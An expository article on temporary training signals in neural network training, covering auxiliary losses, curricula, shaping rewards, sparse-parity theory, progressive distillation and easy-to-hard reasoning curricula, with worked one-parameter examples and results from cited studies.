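# Temporary training signals: how auxiliary objectives and curricula guide early training, and what they leave behind

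## What a temporary training signal is and what it can leave behind

A temporary training signal is help that a neural network receives early in training and loses later. It can be an extra loss, an easier selection of data, a partial reward, a hint, or a bias built into the network. Engineers add it because the task itself often gives an untrained network almost nothing to learn from. For example, a program learning to cross a maze may earn a reward only at the exit. If its random wandering never gets there, every attempt scores zero. A small reward for getting closer distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. The engineers later remove this reward because they want a program that reaches the exit, not one that collects rewards for approaching it. Researchers disagree about whether the early help still affects the finished program, for better or worse.

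### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. In the simplest networks, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function (Petersen and Zech, 2024, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The weights and constants are the parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Training adjusts θ to lower L(θ), the average loss over the training examples.

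The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows. Each training step moves every parameter a short way downhill:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the rule reliably lowers the loss only while η is small, because it treats the slope as constant over the step. The rule also uses only the local slope, and Petersen and Zech stress that for neural networks this carries no general guarantee of reaching the lowest point. The process can stop in a local minimum, a valley with a deeper one somewhere else, or at a saddle point, where the ground is level but is not a valley.

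A network computes intermediate values layer by layer between input and output, and the pattern of those values for a given input is the network's representation of that input. Much of the representation takes shape early in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked features, the recognisable patterns in a network's internal activity, in two small language models. It found that the rate at which new features appear falls about fortyfold over roughly the first 1% of training. A temporary signal used early in training therefore acts while much of the representation is still forming, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether its effects last.

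*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training by reward: an agent observes its situation, a policy picks an action, and the environment responds. The aim is a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. This fits the earlier framework if the loss is minus that sum. But the agent usually has to estimate the gradient from its own attempts, so if they all earn zero reward, the estimate gives no direction in which to change the policy.

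### The general form

Call the loss or reward that counts for the finished model the main objective, L_main. A temporary signal changes the loss at training step t to

L(t) = L_main + w(t) L_aux

where L_aux is the added term and w(t) is its weight, positive at first and zero by the end. Withdrawal is the move to zero. It can happen at once (a hard switch) or gradually (a fade, which resembles the continuation methods of numerical mathematics). When L_aux is an extra loss in the ordinary sense, it is an auxiliary objective.

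While w(t) is above zero, gradient descent minimizes a different function from the target. In *Optimization with Access to Auxiliary Information*, Chayti and Karimireddy (2022) study the general case of a target function f whose gradients are scarce or hard to obtain and a related function h whose gradients are easy to obtain. Examples include transfer learning, where h is a task with plenty of data and f a task with little, and learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. They prove that following h whenever f is unavailable suffers from the bias between the two gradients. Their remedy measures the difference between the gradients at a recent point and adds it to every later step along h, which helps when the two functions have similar curvature. Engineers who use temporary signals mostly skip any such correction and rely on removing the signal to end the bias.

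The other kinds of help, starting with selected data, fit the formula with a little rearrangement. If a domain supplies a share m of each batch, its gradient enters the average update multiplied by m. Showing a network more easy examples is therefore much like giving the loss on easy examples a larger weight. A curriculum, which is a planned order of training data or tasks, is then a schedule for those weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Data Schedule* that the equivalence is imperfect, because the share also determines how many examples go into each gradient estimate, and so how noisy the estimate is.

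Partial rewards are a simpler case. *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts a reward of 1 for reaching a goal with a dense reward that grows as the agent's state becomes more like the goal. Multiplying the dense reward by w(t) and flipping its sign gives L_aux. Researchers call many such added rewards shaping rewards.

Suppose a share w of the training problems includes part of the solution as a hint. The average loss is (1 − w) L_main + w L_hint, which equals L_main + w (L_hint − L_main). The auxiliary term is the loss with the hint minus the loss without it.

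A temporary training signal can be a bias built into the network. In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the networks behind modern language models, in which attention scores determine how strongly each position in a sequence draws on every other. They added to each score a learned term that depends on the distance between the two positions, multiplied by a gate g between 0 and 1. The loss then depends on g as well as the network's parameters θ. If the finished model has to work at g = 0, the main objective is L(θ, 0), and the temporary part is L(θ, g) − L(θ, 0), which is zero when g = 0.

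Large training runs use several of these devices at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the engineers who trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with 284 billion parameters, began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and lengthened them in stages to a million. They used full attention for the first trillion tokens before introducing sparse attention, which requires less computation. An extra loss for predicting beyond the next token had weight 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 near the end, so it was reduced but never removed and was not strictly temporary. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a clearer example of a temporary signal in a later model. The engineers trained the image-processing part with the help of a language model, then discarded the language model and kept the rest.

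### Learning-rate warm-up is a different thing

The DeepSeek-V4 recipe also uses learning-rate warm-up, raising the learning rate linearly over the first 2,000 steps. Warm-up and temporary signals both happen early and then stop, but warm-up changes the step size η, while a temporary signal changes the loss L whose gradient the network follows. If θ is at a point where the gradient of the main loss is zero, plain gradient descent with warm-up leaves it there at any step size, but an auxiliary loss will generally move it away.

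The explanations for why warm-up works do not involve a second target either. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, tested it across several kinds of network and found that its main benefit by far is letting the network tolerate a larger final learning rate. When the final rate was fixed, a longer warm-up helped only marginally. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, offer a reason based on the curvature of the loss, which they show for several basic architectures is at most H₀ + H₁ (L − L*), where L is the loss, L* is its lowest possible value, and H₀ and H₁ are constants. Early in training, when the loss is high, the slope can change quickly and long steps are unsafe. Longer steps become safe as the loss falls. Warm-up can still affect which solution a run reaches, because step lengths alter the path, and this complicates experiments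 on temporary signals.

### Two examples with one parameter

Suppose the network has a single parameter θ and the main loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is smallest at θ = 1. The gradient is θ − 1, so with step size 0.1, each step multiplies the error θ − 1 by 0.9.

Suppose training starts at θ = 0, with the auxiliary loss ½(θ − 3)² added at weight 1 for the first 50 steps. By then, θ has almost exactly reached 2, the minimum of the combined loss. When the auxiliary loss is removed, the error is 1. It falls to 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two, and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, after 50. Further training can make it arbitrarily small. A different auxiliary loss would have put θ somewhere else at step 50, but the error would then have shrunk by the same factor at each step.

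The bowl can also be shallow. If the main loss is 0.005 (θ − 1)², each step multiplies the error by 0.999. About 95% of the error remains after 50 steps, and reducing it to 0.5% takes more than 5,000 steps. This kind of trace is temporary in principle, but a training run of ordinary length could easily end before it disappears.

Now suppose the main loss is (θ² − 1)², which has two valleys, at θ = −1 and θ = +1, with a hill between them at 0. Each valley has a basin, the region from which gradient descent leads to that valley. A run that starts at θ = −0.1 ends at −1. If we add the auxiliary loss −θ, which pushes θ to the right, for one step with learning rate 0.1, θ moves to about −0.04. This is still left of the hilltop, so θ goes to −1 once the auxiliary loss is removed. If the auxiliary loss stays for a second step, θ reaches about +0.04 and then ends at +1. Further training on the main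 loss will not bring it back, because the downhill direction everywhere in that basin is toward +1.

Whether a trace is permanent doesn't determine whether it is harmful. This one is harmless because both valleys have a loss of zero. Adding 0.2θ to the loss tilts it and makes the trace a distortion. Three steps of the same push now carry θ over the hill, and it settles where the loss is about 0.4 higher than in the valley it would otherwise have reached. With the tilt reversed, the same kind of push moves a run into the better valley when it would otherwise have ended in the worse one.

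Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, and it is not obvious which picture fits them. Petersen and Zech review theoretical arguments that extra parameters tend to connect the valleys of the loss, and that most level points short of the best minima are saddle points. These arguments give some reason to expect fewer traps than the second example suggests. Li and colleagues report a result that looks like the bowl. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics and then 26.25 billion tokens of general-knowledge text. During the second stage, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 17.74 points to 0.76, so almost nothing of the early stage was left on that measure. Training on the same tokens in the opposite order gave a final GSM8K score of 36.62. Order therefore had a large effect on the final model, chiefly because the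 most recent training data outweighed what came before.

### The forms a lasting trace can take

A temporary training signal can leave several kinds of lasting trace. A difference between a run with the signal and a matched run without it is a lasting trace if it remains after the signal is removed and training continues.

Dependence means that the model performs well only while the signal is present. Yang and colleagues trained transformers with about 35,000 parameters on associative recall, a task in which the model reads pairs of keys and values, then gives the value for a queried key. When the gate on the positional bias could settle at any value during training, accuracy was 0.77 with the bias on and 0.10 with it off. Another 2,550 training steps without the bias raised accuracy with it off only to 0.18. Dependence can also be partial. In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training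 Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) studied a small network that stores associations in a matrix. During each read from the matrix, an aid evens out the strengths of the stored patterns. Seven of nine successful networks still solved the task with the aid switched off, but their average accuracy dropped from 97% to 88%.

A trace can also be a different solution of equal quality, as in the untilted two-valley example, but such a trace is hard to attribute to the temporary signal. Yang and colleagues examined three runs that differed only in their random seed, and in each run a different attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) did most of the retrieval. If chance alone rearranges a network's internals this much, a rearrangement after a temporary signal is weak evidence that the signal caused it, and no evidence of harm.

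A reduced ability to learn is more troubling, because a model can score normally on the main objective and show no problem until it has to learn something new. Three terms describe aspects of this problem. Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new things as training goes on. Primacy bias is the extent to which early data or experience impairs later learning. A critical period is an early stretch of training in which a disturbance does harm that later training does not undo.

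Finally, the trace can be a useful bias, a lasting tendency towards solutions that serve the main objective better. Yang and colleagues held the gate at 0.5 for 600 steps, faded it to zero over the next 450 and trained without it up to step 3,600. Accuracy with the bias off was then 0.73, compared with 0.09 for transformers that never had the bias, so nearly all of the model's ability on this task came from the earlier help. On another task, inferring a linear function from examples, the transformer learned well without the bias (an error of 0.072, against 0.065 after a fade), so the bias had little lasting effect.

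### What a fair test needs

To show that a temporary signal left a trace, an experimenter needs a matched control, which is a run with the same model, data budget, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, but without the signal. The schedule must also give the control a reasonable chance of succeeding. Aquino-Michaels's networks stay at chance level for hundreds or thousands of steps and then improve abruptly. Under the original schedule, which lowered the learning rate over 2,000 steps, 9 of 16 aided networks solved the task, compared with only 3 of 16 unaided ones. Spreading the decay over 4,000 steps raised the unaided count at step 2,000 to 11 of 16, so a better schedule could provide much of the aid's apparent benefit. Some benefit remained, since all 16 aided networks eventually solved the task under the longer schedule, compared with 13 unaided ones.

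The aid also complicates the comparison by making each step about six times slower. When Aquino-Michaels gave both versions equal computing time and a constant learning rate, 14 of 16 unaided networks succeeded, compared with 13 of 16 aided ones. Comparing the versions by steps shows how the signal affects learning, but comparing them by computing time is more useful for deciding whether to use it.

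The final evaluation must take place with the signal off. A model tested with its hints or built-in bias still active can perform well but fail without them, as the 0.77 and 0.10 above illustrate. Leaving the signal on can also make a successful fade look like a failure. In a larger transformer that had been through a fade, Yang and colleagues measured 0.73 with the gate at zero, but only 0.43 when they reset the gate to its untrained value.

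Training must also continue long after withdrawal. In the runs that Yang and colleagues traced, the gate reached zero at about step 1,050, but individual heads became important to the unaided model only at step 1,200, and the clearest signs of retrieval appeared at step 1,500. A measurement at the moment of withdrawal would have missed the circuit. Stopping early can also make a passing effect look permanent. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives an early advantage for frequent tokens over rare ones, and argues that a stopping rule based on average loss may preserve it by ending training before the model has fully learned the rare ones. No fixed number of steps is enough for every case, so it is better to measure the gap from the control at several points after withdrawal to see whether it is still closing.

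### Four views

Some researchers hold that gradient descent cannot find certain targets unless early guidance first brings the network close enough to them. Others hold that the order of training rarely changes the final model if training on the main objective lasts long enough. A third view is that early training can do damage that no amount of later training repairs. Still other researchers use an early signal because they want its lasting effect.

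## The view that some targets cannot be found without early guidance

Some functions are easy for a network to represent but very hard for gradient descent to find, because no partly correct answer scores better than a guess. These functions are the strongest case for the view that early guidance is indispensable. An agent that never earns a reward faces a similar difficulty, but the mathematics is clearest for a problem called sparse parity, where one can calculate how much information the labels give about the answer and how much more they give after a change in the training data.

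### A target that gives no partial credit

The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of these bits, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner has to find out which k bits are relevant. With d = 100 and k = 6, there are about 1.19 billion possible sets.

Suppose each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Inputs of this kind are called uniform. A learner that has correctly identified five of the six relevant bits can multiply them together, but the sixth bit still flips the result half the time. The product of the five therefore agrees with the label on half of all inputs, exactly as often as a coin toss would. Write χ_S(x) for the product of the bits in a set S. For any two sets S and S′, the average over uniform inputs is

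E[χ_S(x) χ_S′(x)] = 1 if S = S′, and 0 otherwise

because any bit that belongs to only one of the sets averages to zero. No other function of fewer than k bits correlates with the label either. A network that is getting closer to the right set therefore shows no improvement in accuracy, and early training looks like random guessing.

Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so about 30 examples are enough in principle to single out one set among 1.19 billion. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, finds the set quickly from roughly d examples if the labels contain no errors. But each step of gradient descent follows the mean gradient over a batch of examples. Theorists model such learners as using statistical queries, which means they can obtain only the average of some quantity over the data, with a small error. A query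 about any wrong set of bits returns roughly zero, so the learner has to work through an enormous number of sets.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of queries needed is of order dᵏ. This theorem applies to a restricted class of learners and does not depend on any unproved conjecture about what computers can do efficiently, but it does not cover every use of gradient descent. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) points to a specially built network that learns parities of any size with small batches, though its design is very different from those in ordinary use.

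### Progress that the loss does not show

Ordinary networks do learn small sparse parities without help. Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks, small transformers and several less usual designs on inputs of 10 to 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits. For nearly all of the designs, at every batch size from 1 to 1,024, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of 25 random trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The rest needed larger batches. In most of the training curves, error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell suddenly.

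Several of the measurements suggest that the network is not searching at random during the plateau. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k, whereas a blind search over parameters would take time exponential in d. A random search would also sometimes succeed early, since its single most likely moment of success is the first attempt, but none of a million training runs finished much earlier than usual. Runs that started from the same initial weights but used different random examples took similar amounts of time, so the starting point largely determined how long the plateau would last.

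Suppose a unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, with every weight starting at 1. Up to sign, the gradient for the weight on bit i is the average of y·x_i, where y is the label, counting only inputs that activate the unit. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in y·x_i and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 bits; otherwise the product has k + 1 bits. Both products average to zero over all inputs, but over the inputs that activate the unit they have small nonzero averages, and the average for k − 1 bits is larger in size. The gradient therefore distinguishes the relevant weights from the first step. The difference shrinks as d^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples, which is ten billion for d = 100 and k = 6, ignoring constants.

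A simplified network shows why the improvement appears so suddenly. It multiplies together k weighted sums, each over a separate block of the input that contains one relevant bit. Each relevant weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If they all start at 1, they obey dw/dt = w^(k−1). With k = 6, the time left before w becomes infinite is 1/(4w⁴), so w spends fifteen sixteenths of the run growing from 1 to 2. With blocks of 16 bits, accuracy is still close to 50% when w reaches 2, because the irrelevant bits in each block outweigh the relevant one. Barak and colleagues prove that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time such a network spends with an error above 49% approaches one as the blocks get larger.

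Given these findings, "cannot" is better read as "cannot within a fixed training budget". An unaided network on sparse parity is in a situation more like the shallow bowl with one parameter, where the slope points the right way but is extremely small, than like being stuck in the wrong valley. The lower bound on queries grows by a factor of about d with every additional relevant bit, so going from 6 to 10 relevant bits among 100 multiplies it by about 100 million. On larger problems, measured training times grew even faster than the power law from small ones would predict.

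### How biased inputs reveal the relevant bits

The labels become much more informative if most of the bits are +1. When k is small, the label is then usually +1 too, and when it is −1, the cause is often one of the few −1 bits. Comparing the label with individual bits then shows which bits affect it.

To calculate how much this helps, let each bit have mean μ, independently of the others. The label is a product of k independent bits, so its mean is μᵏ. For a relevant bit i, the product y·x_i contains x_i twice, which leaves k − 1 bits and a mean of μ^(k−1). For an irrelevant bit, it contains k + 1 different bits and has mean μ^(k+1). The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

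relevant bit: μ^(k−1) − μᵏ·μ = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

irrelevant bit: μ^(k+1) − μᵏ·μ = 0

Distinguishing a covariance c from zero takes on the order of 1/c² examples. For six relevant bits this gives the following figures.

| Mean of each bit, μ | −1 bits per 100 | Covariance with a relevant bit | Examples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 45 | 0.00001 | 10 billion |
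| 0.5 | 25 | 0.023 | 1,800 |
| 0.845 | 8 | 0.12 | 66 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.036 | 780 |

The counts leave out a factor that grows slowly with d, which arises because the learner has to test every bit while avoiding false alarms. The best value of μ is √((k−1)/(k+1)), or about 0.845 for k = 6. The other relevant bits scramble the label too often if the bias is smaller, and if it is larger, almost every input is the same string of +1s and there is little to learn from. At the best value, the covariance falls only in proportion to 1/k as k grows. By this estimate, 20 relevant bits would need only about 740 examples, though there are more than 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 bits among 100.

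A network can identify the relevant bits and still fail to compute the label. Cornacchia and Mossel found that networks trained only on strongly biased inputs quickly reached zero training loss but still made errors on uniform inputs. Inputs with about eight −1 bits in 100 provide very little information about how to label inputs with fifty, so the bias has to be temporary. Their curriculum begins with biased inputs and then moves to uniform ones. They prove that this curriculum lets a two-layer network learn any parity of an even number of bits, k, using an amount of computation that is a fixed power of d, whatever the value of k. They also found the curriculum effective in experiments with 20 relevant bits among 100.

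This comparison favours the curriculum because it assumes that someone can supply labelled examples with any chosen bias. A learner restricted to uniform inputs has worse data as well as a different schedule.

### A proof that order can matter

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) isolates the effect of order by giving an ordinary learner and a curriculum learner the same data. A small share ρ of the examples are sparse, meaning that most of their bits are +1, and the rest are uniform. The ordinary learner draws random batches from the whole set. The curriculum learner trains first on the sparse examples and then on everything. One can sort the examples by counting their −1s, without knowing which bits are relevant. In the experiments, the sorting took less than a second for ten million examples of 100 bits.

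The curriculum learner provably reaches any fixed accuracy in about d steps, up to logarithmic factors. If ρ is no more than about d^(−3−δ) for some positive δ, the ordinary learner needs at least about d^(1+δ) steps to do noticeably better than chance. With δ = 1, the curriculum learner needs about d steps and the ordinary learner at least about d².

The proof uses the covariance calculated above. In the first phase, only the first layer of the network learns, starting from zero and using only sparse examples. The average gradient on each relevant weight is proportional to μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), and on each irrelevant weight it is close to zero. After about d steps, the relevant weights have reached roughly the same value while the others remain near zero, so the first layer in effect adds up the relevant bits. That sum determines the label, which alternates between +1 and −1 as the sum rises.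 In the second phase, the second layer fits this alternating pattern on the full data, which is a convex problem with no poor local minima.

The theorem applies under conditions that ordinary training does not meet:

- The two layers learn separately. The first layer stays frozen during the second phase, so later training cannot erase what it has learned. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether this trace would survive if every layer kept learning.
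- The lower bound for the ordinary learner assumes random noise in every gradient, very large batches and at least six relevant bits. No one has a technique for proving such a bound for stochastic gradient descent without added noise.
- The sparse examples have to be extremely rare. With d = 100 and δ = 1, they make up about one example in 100 million. The curriculum saves training steps, but someone has to collect enough data to find the sparse examples in the first place.

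The experiments relax some of these conditions. Abbe and colleagues trained all layers of a larger network together, without added noise and with batches of 64, on a parity of five bits among 100. With a fresh batch at every step, the number of steps under the curriculum did not depend on ρ, while the ordinary learner needed more steps as ρ fell. With a fixed dataset, the reduction in examples needed was largest when 1% of them were sparse. When half were sparse, the curriculum gave no benefit and slowed learning, probably because half of every ordinary batch already carried the useful covariance. The ordinary learner also succeeded without any sparse examples once it had a million uniform ones. So the curriculum greatly reduced the training needed for this five-bit target, but was not necessary for learning it.

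Early guidance also has to address the right part of the target. Abbe and colleagues tried a sum of two parities, one of five bits and a smaller term that used six other bits. Starting with sparse examples helped the network learn the five-bit term but helped little with the six-bit term. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed an extreme case, the Hamming mixture, whose label is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are +1 and of a different set otherwise. Training first on inputs with mostly −1 bits can identify the first set perfectly and reveal nothing about the second. They prove that for any curriculum of this type with a bounded number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. They conjecture that gradually changing the proportion of +1s would solve the problem, since the training data would then pass through every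 proportion.

### Half-trained teachers as an unplanned curriculum

Useful early guidance can also arise without anyone designing it. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" network. The student usually learns from the finished teacher, but in progressive distillation it learns from a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during training, in the order they were saved.

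Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this view on the parity of six bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. They trained the teacher for 20 million steps and saved a checkpoint every 100,000. A student that learned from the checkpoints in order learned as fast as much larger networks, and faster than a student that learned only from the finished teacher.

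To find out which checkpoints mattered, they trained students with a single intermediate checkpoint of the teacher for a million steps and then with the finished teacher. They tested checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the teacher's sudden improvement, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Only the middle one enabled the student to reach 100% accuracy. At that point the teacher's outputs correlated with each of the six relevant bits individually. These correlations were much weaker before the sudden improvement and faded after it.

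A less accurate teacher was therefore more useful than a perfect one. A perfect teacher outputs only the parity labels, which are already in the data. A half-trained teacher's mistakes depend on the relevant bits, so its outputs have the kind of covariance that biased inputs produce. Panigrahi and colleagues made the teacher's outputs almost pure yes-or-no answers, so the benefit is unlikely to have come from information about the teacher's confidence.

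Their theory gives a similar account. After the first phase of training, a simplified teacher's output has a correlation of at least order 1/k with each relevant bit. The student can then identify those bits from on the order of k² examples, times a logarithmic factor, which matches the 1/c² rule. Learning them from the parity labels takes a network of modest width on the order of d^(k−1) examples.

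But the teacher had to find the bits too, and it did so without guidance in about ten million steps, far below the ten billion examples estimated earlier for one unit with equal starting weights. Panigrahi and colleagues attribute the speed of wide networks to the many searches their units carry out in parallel. A network 500 times as wide as the small student could find what the student could not find in the time available. Progressive distillation lets the student benefit from this search, but the search still has to be run once.

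There is some evidence of the same effect in language. The researchers trained a version of BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words, on artificial grammars and then on Wikipedia and books. The teacher's loss again fell sharply after a plateau. Around the middle of the fall, the teacher relied most heavily on the words immediately next to the gap. In the grammar experiments, a checkpoint from that point was the best single checkpoint for training the student. On the real text, progressive distillation also gave the student higher accuracy than learning from the finished teacher. These results support the view less strongly than the parity results do, because the student learned something with either method.

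### Building long computations from short ones

Sparse parity is an artificial problem, but reasoning in several steps has a related structure, because getting some of the steps right need not bring the final answer any closer. For example, a prompt might say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask when John plays. The answer requires a fact missing from the prompt, that a quarterback plays football. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical problem in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. The network starts from one of N items and follows 2k links, alternating between links it must learn in training and links given in the input.

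They prove that a statistical-query learner given only examples of the full k-fold problem requires a number of queries or examples that grows exponentially with k, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and k if it trains on problems of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k. The first layer learns single steps, and each later layer joins two stretches computed by the layer below. The proof of this second result uses a simplified transformer, with some weights fixed in advance and one large gradient step per layer at each stage.

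Wang and colleagues also prove that the sizes need not come in order. Training on all of them at once works about as well, because a layer receives almost no gradient until the layer below it produces useful output. The layers therefore learn in sequence even when the sizes are mixed. In an experiment, a standard transformer succeeded when trained on a mixture of 1-, 2- and 4-fold problems but failed when trained on 4-fold problems alone.

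This narrows what the view can claim, because easy examples can be necessary even without a schedule. They stay in the mixture throughout training, so they are not a temporary signal. The parity experiments suggest that a schedule matters when easy examples are rare. Training had to start with the sparse examples when the rest of the data would otherwise have swamped them, but this order brought no gain when they made up half of each batch.

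Success can also depend on what the network carries over from one stage to the next. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a curriculum for parity that frees one more bit at each stage and holds the remaining bits at +1. Each stage also gives the network an extra internal token, a vector that can store the parity so far, so the next stage requires only one more multiplication. This method did substantially better than a curriculum that changed only the data.

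Similar arithmetic applies to language models trained to reason using a checker that marks only the final answer. Suppose a problem takes L steps, and at each step the model picks among d options, only one of which is correct. A model that chooses at random succeeds about once in dᴸ attempts. If it first masters one step, then two, and so on, each stage adds only one unfamiliar choice, and the first success at that stage takes about d attempts. With d = 10 and L = 6, the first successes at all six stages take about 60 attempts in total, compared with about a million for choosing every step at random.

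In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for transformers trained by reinforcement learning. It covers curricula in which problems grow longer and those in which hints grow shorter. Their general condition is that a curriculum helps exactly when its stages take less work in total than learning the target directly, which is little more than a definition. The more substantial result is their proof that a broad class of step-by-step problems meets this condition, provided that the original model gives each option a comparable probability.

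A learner can even construct its own curriculum. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies computations in which a state changes T times according to a fixed but unknown rule, as when a program keeps a running total. The paper's algorithm cuts long computations into short blocks, learns the blocks and chains the results. Errors accumulate along the chain, but a chain of L blocks is right at least three quarters of the time if each block fails at most once in 4L times. To reach this accuracy, the algorithm trains several models, each concentrating on cases that the earlier ones got wrong, and lets them vote. The number of correct intermediate states it needs grows more slowly than any power of T, whereas a learner that trains on every intermediate state needs a number proportional to T.

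Rajaraman and colleagues also treat a setting closer to reinforcement learning, in which a checker only confirms or rejects guesses. A model that solves one block half the time will solve twenty in a row about once in a million attempts, so training directly on the long problem yields almost no successes. Their algorithm needs the starting model to be competent only on single blocks. However, it assumes that the current state and input fully determine the next state, and that the checker can also judge intermediate states. The algorithm produces a collection of models that vote, so the result concerns how efficiently a long skill can be learned and provides little evidence about what gradient descent would preserve within one network.

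Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, consider a simpler procedure that is closer to practice. In each round the model answers a set of questions, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. A better model gets more answers accepted, so it has more training data in the next round. They compare rounds of increasing difficulty with the same number of rounds on a fixed mixture of easy and hard questions. The curriculum has a higher guaranteed score than the mixture if the gaps in difficulty are moderate, each round has enough questions and the starting model is good enough. A higher guarantee need not mean a higher score, though their experiments on a graph problem and on standard mathematics tests were consistent with the theory. If the starting model gets too few questions right, the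 guarantee of steady improvement disappears, because too few correct answers remain to train on.

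## The view that training order rarely changes the final model

Researchers who doubt the value of curricula can accept that order matters for sparse parity, where random examples give a network almost no signal to learn from, but they regard such problems as unusual. In their view, a random batch on most tasks contains some examples that the network is ready to learn, so the network progresses from easy to hard without anyone sorting the data. A deliberate order may speed up early training, but they think a network trained in random order catches up and ends up just as good.

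### Starting small

The dispute is older than modern deep learning. In *Learning and development in neural networks: the importance of starting small* (1993), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier words. Many of the sentences contained relative clauses, as in "the dog that the boys chase runs", so a verb could be several words away from its subject.

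Elman's network failed when he trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start, but it succeeded when he began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he wiped its memory every few words at first and then gradually extended its memory. He suggested that children's limited memory may help them learn language in the same way.

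Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar simulations in 1999 and could not reproduce the finding that networks need to start small. Their networks learned from the full mixture without staging. When they made the artificial language more like English, by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small hurt performance. So when a network fails on randomly ordered data, the cause may be its other training settings, and a curriculum that fixes the problem may be only one of several ways to do so.

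### Three orders compared on images

By 2020, researchers had reported successes with both easy-first and hard-first order, and many failures of both. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when order helps. They scored each training image's difficulty by how reliably networks that hadn't trained on the image classified it correctly. A pacing function then set how many images were available at each step, starting with a fraction *b* of the dataset and reaching the full dataset after a fraction *a* of the training time. They combined six curve shapes, six values of *a* and five values of *b* to get 180 schedules.

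For each schedule, they added the images easiest first, hardest first or in random order. The random version is a control that separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of starting with a small dataset.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each network trained for 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. Many schedules beat the average result of ordinary training, but the best of 180 schedules would probably beat an average by luck even if none of them helped. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained 540 networks in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three and used the best group's mean as a baseline. No schedule in any order significantly beat this baseline. On CIFAR-10, the highest mean accuracy came from adding images in random order. The researchers also found no significant benefit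 on FOOD101, a set with 75,000 training photographs of food.

Easy-first order did help when training was short. It brought no advantage at 17,600 steps, a clear one at 1,760 and a larger one at 352, which is a single pass through the data. At 352 steps, adding images in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from repeating a small set of images, whether or not they were easy. The pattern resembles the one-parameter bowl, where early help matters only until further training erases its effect.

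The other exception was mislabelled data. Wu and colleagues shuffled between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, and training on easy examples first worked much better than the other orders at every noise level. However, the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise never used the mislabelled images, so their benefit came from filtering the data, which doesn't require any particular order.

### Reasoning problems

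Image classification may be an unfair test of curricula, since recognising one photograph rarely depends on having learned to recognise another. Reasoning problems are more promising, because long ones contain short ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training order affected six language models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters that had already finished their general training.

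The study used three kinds of artificial problem. In the first, a chain of people give each other objects or compare how many they have, and each link adds one step of arithmetic. The second asks for the sum of a list of quantities. The third is a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, the models trained on chains of one to five steps and were then tested on chains of up to 18. Some models learned from worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward mainly for the correct final answer.

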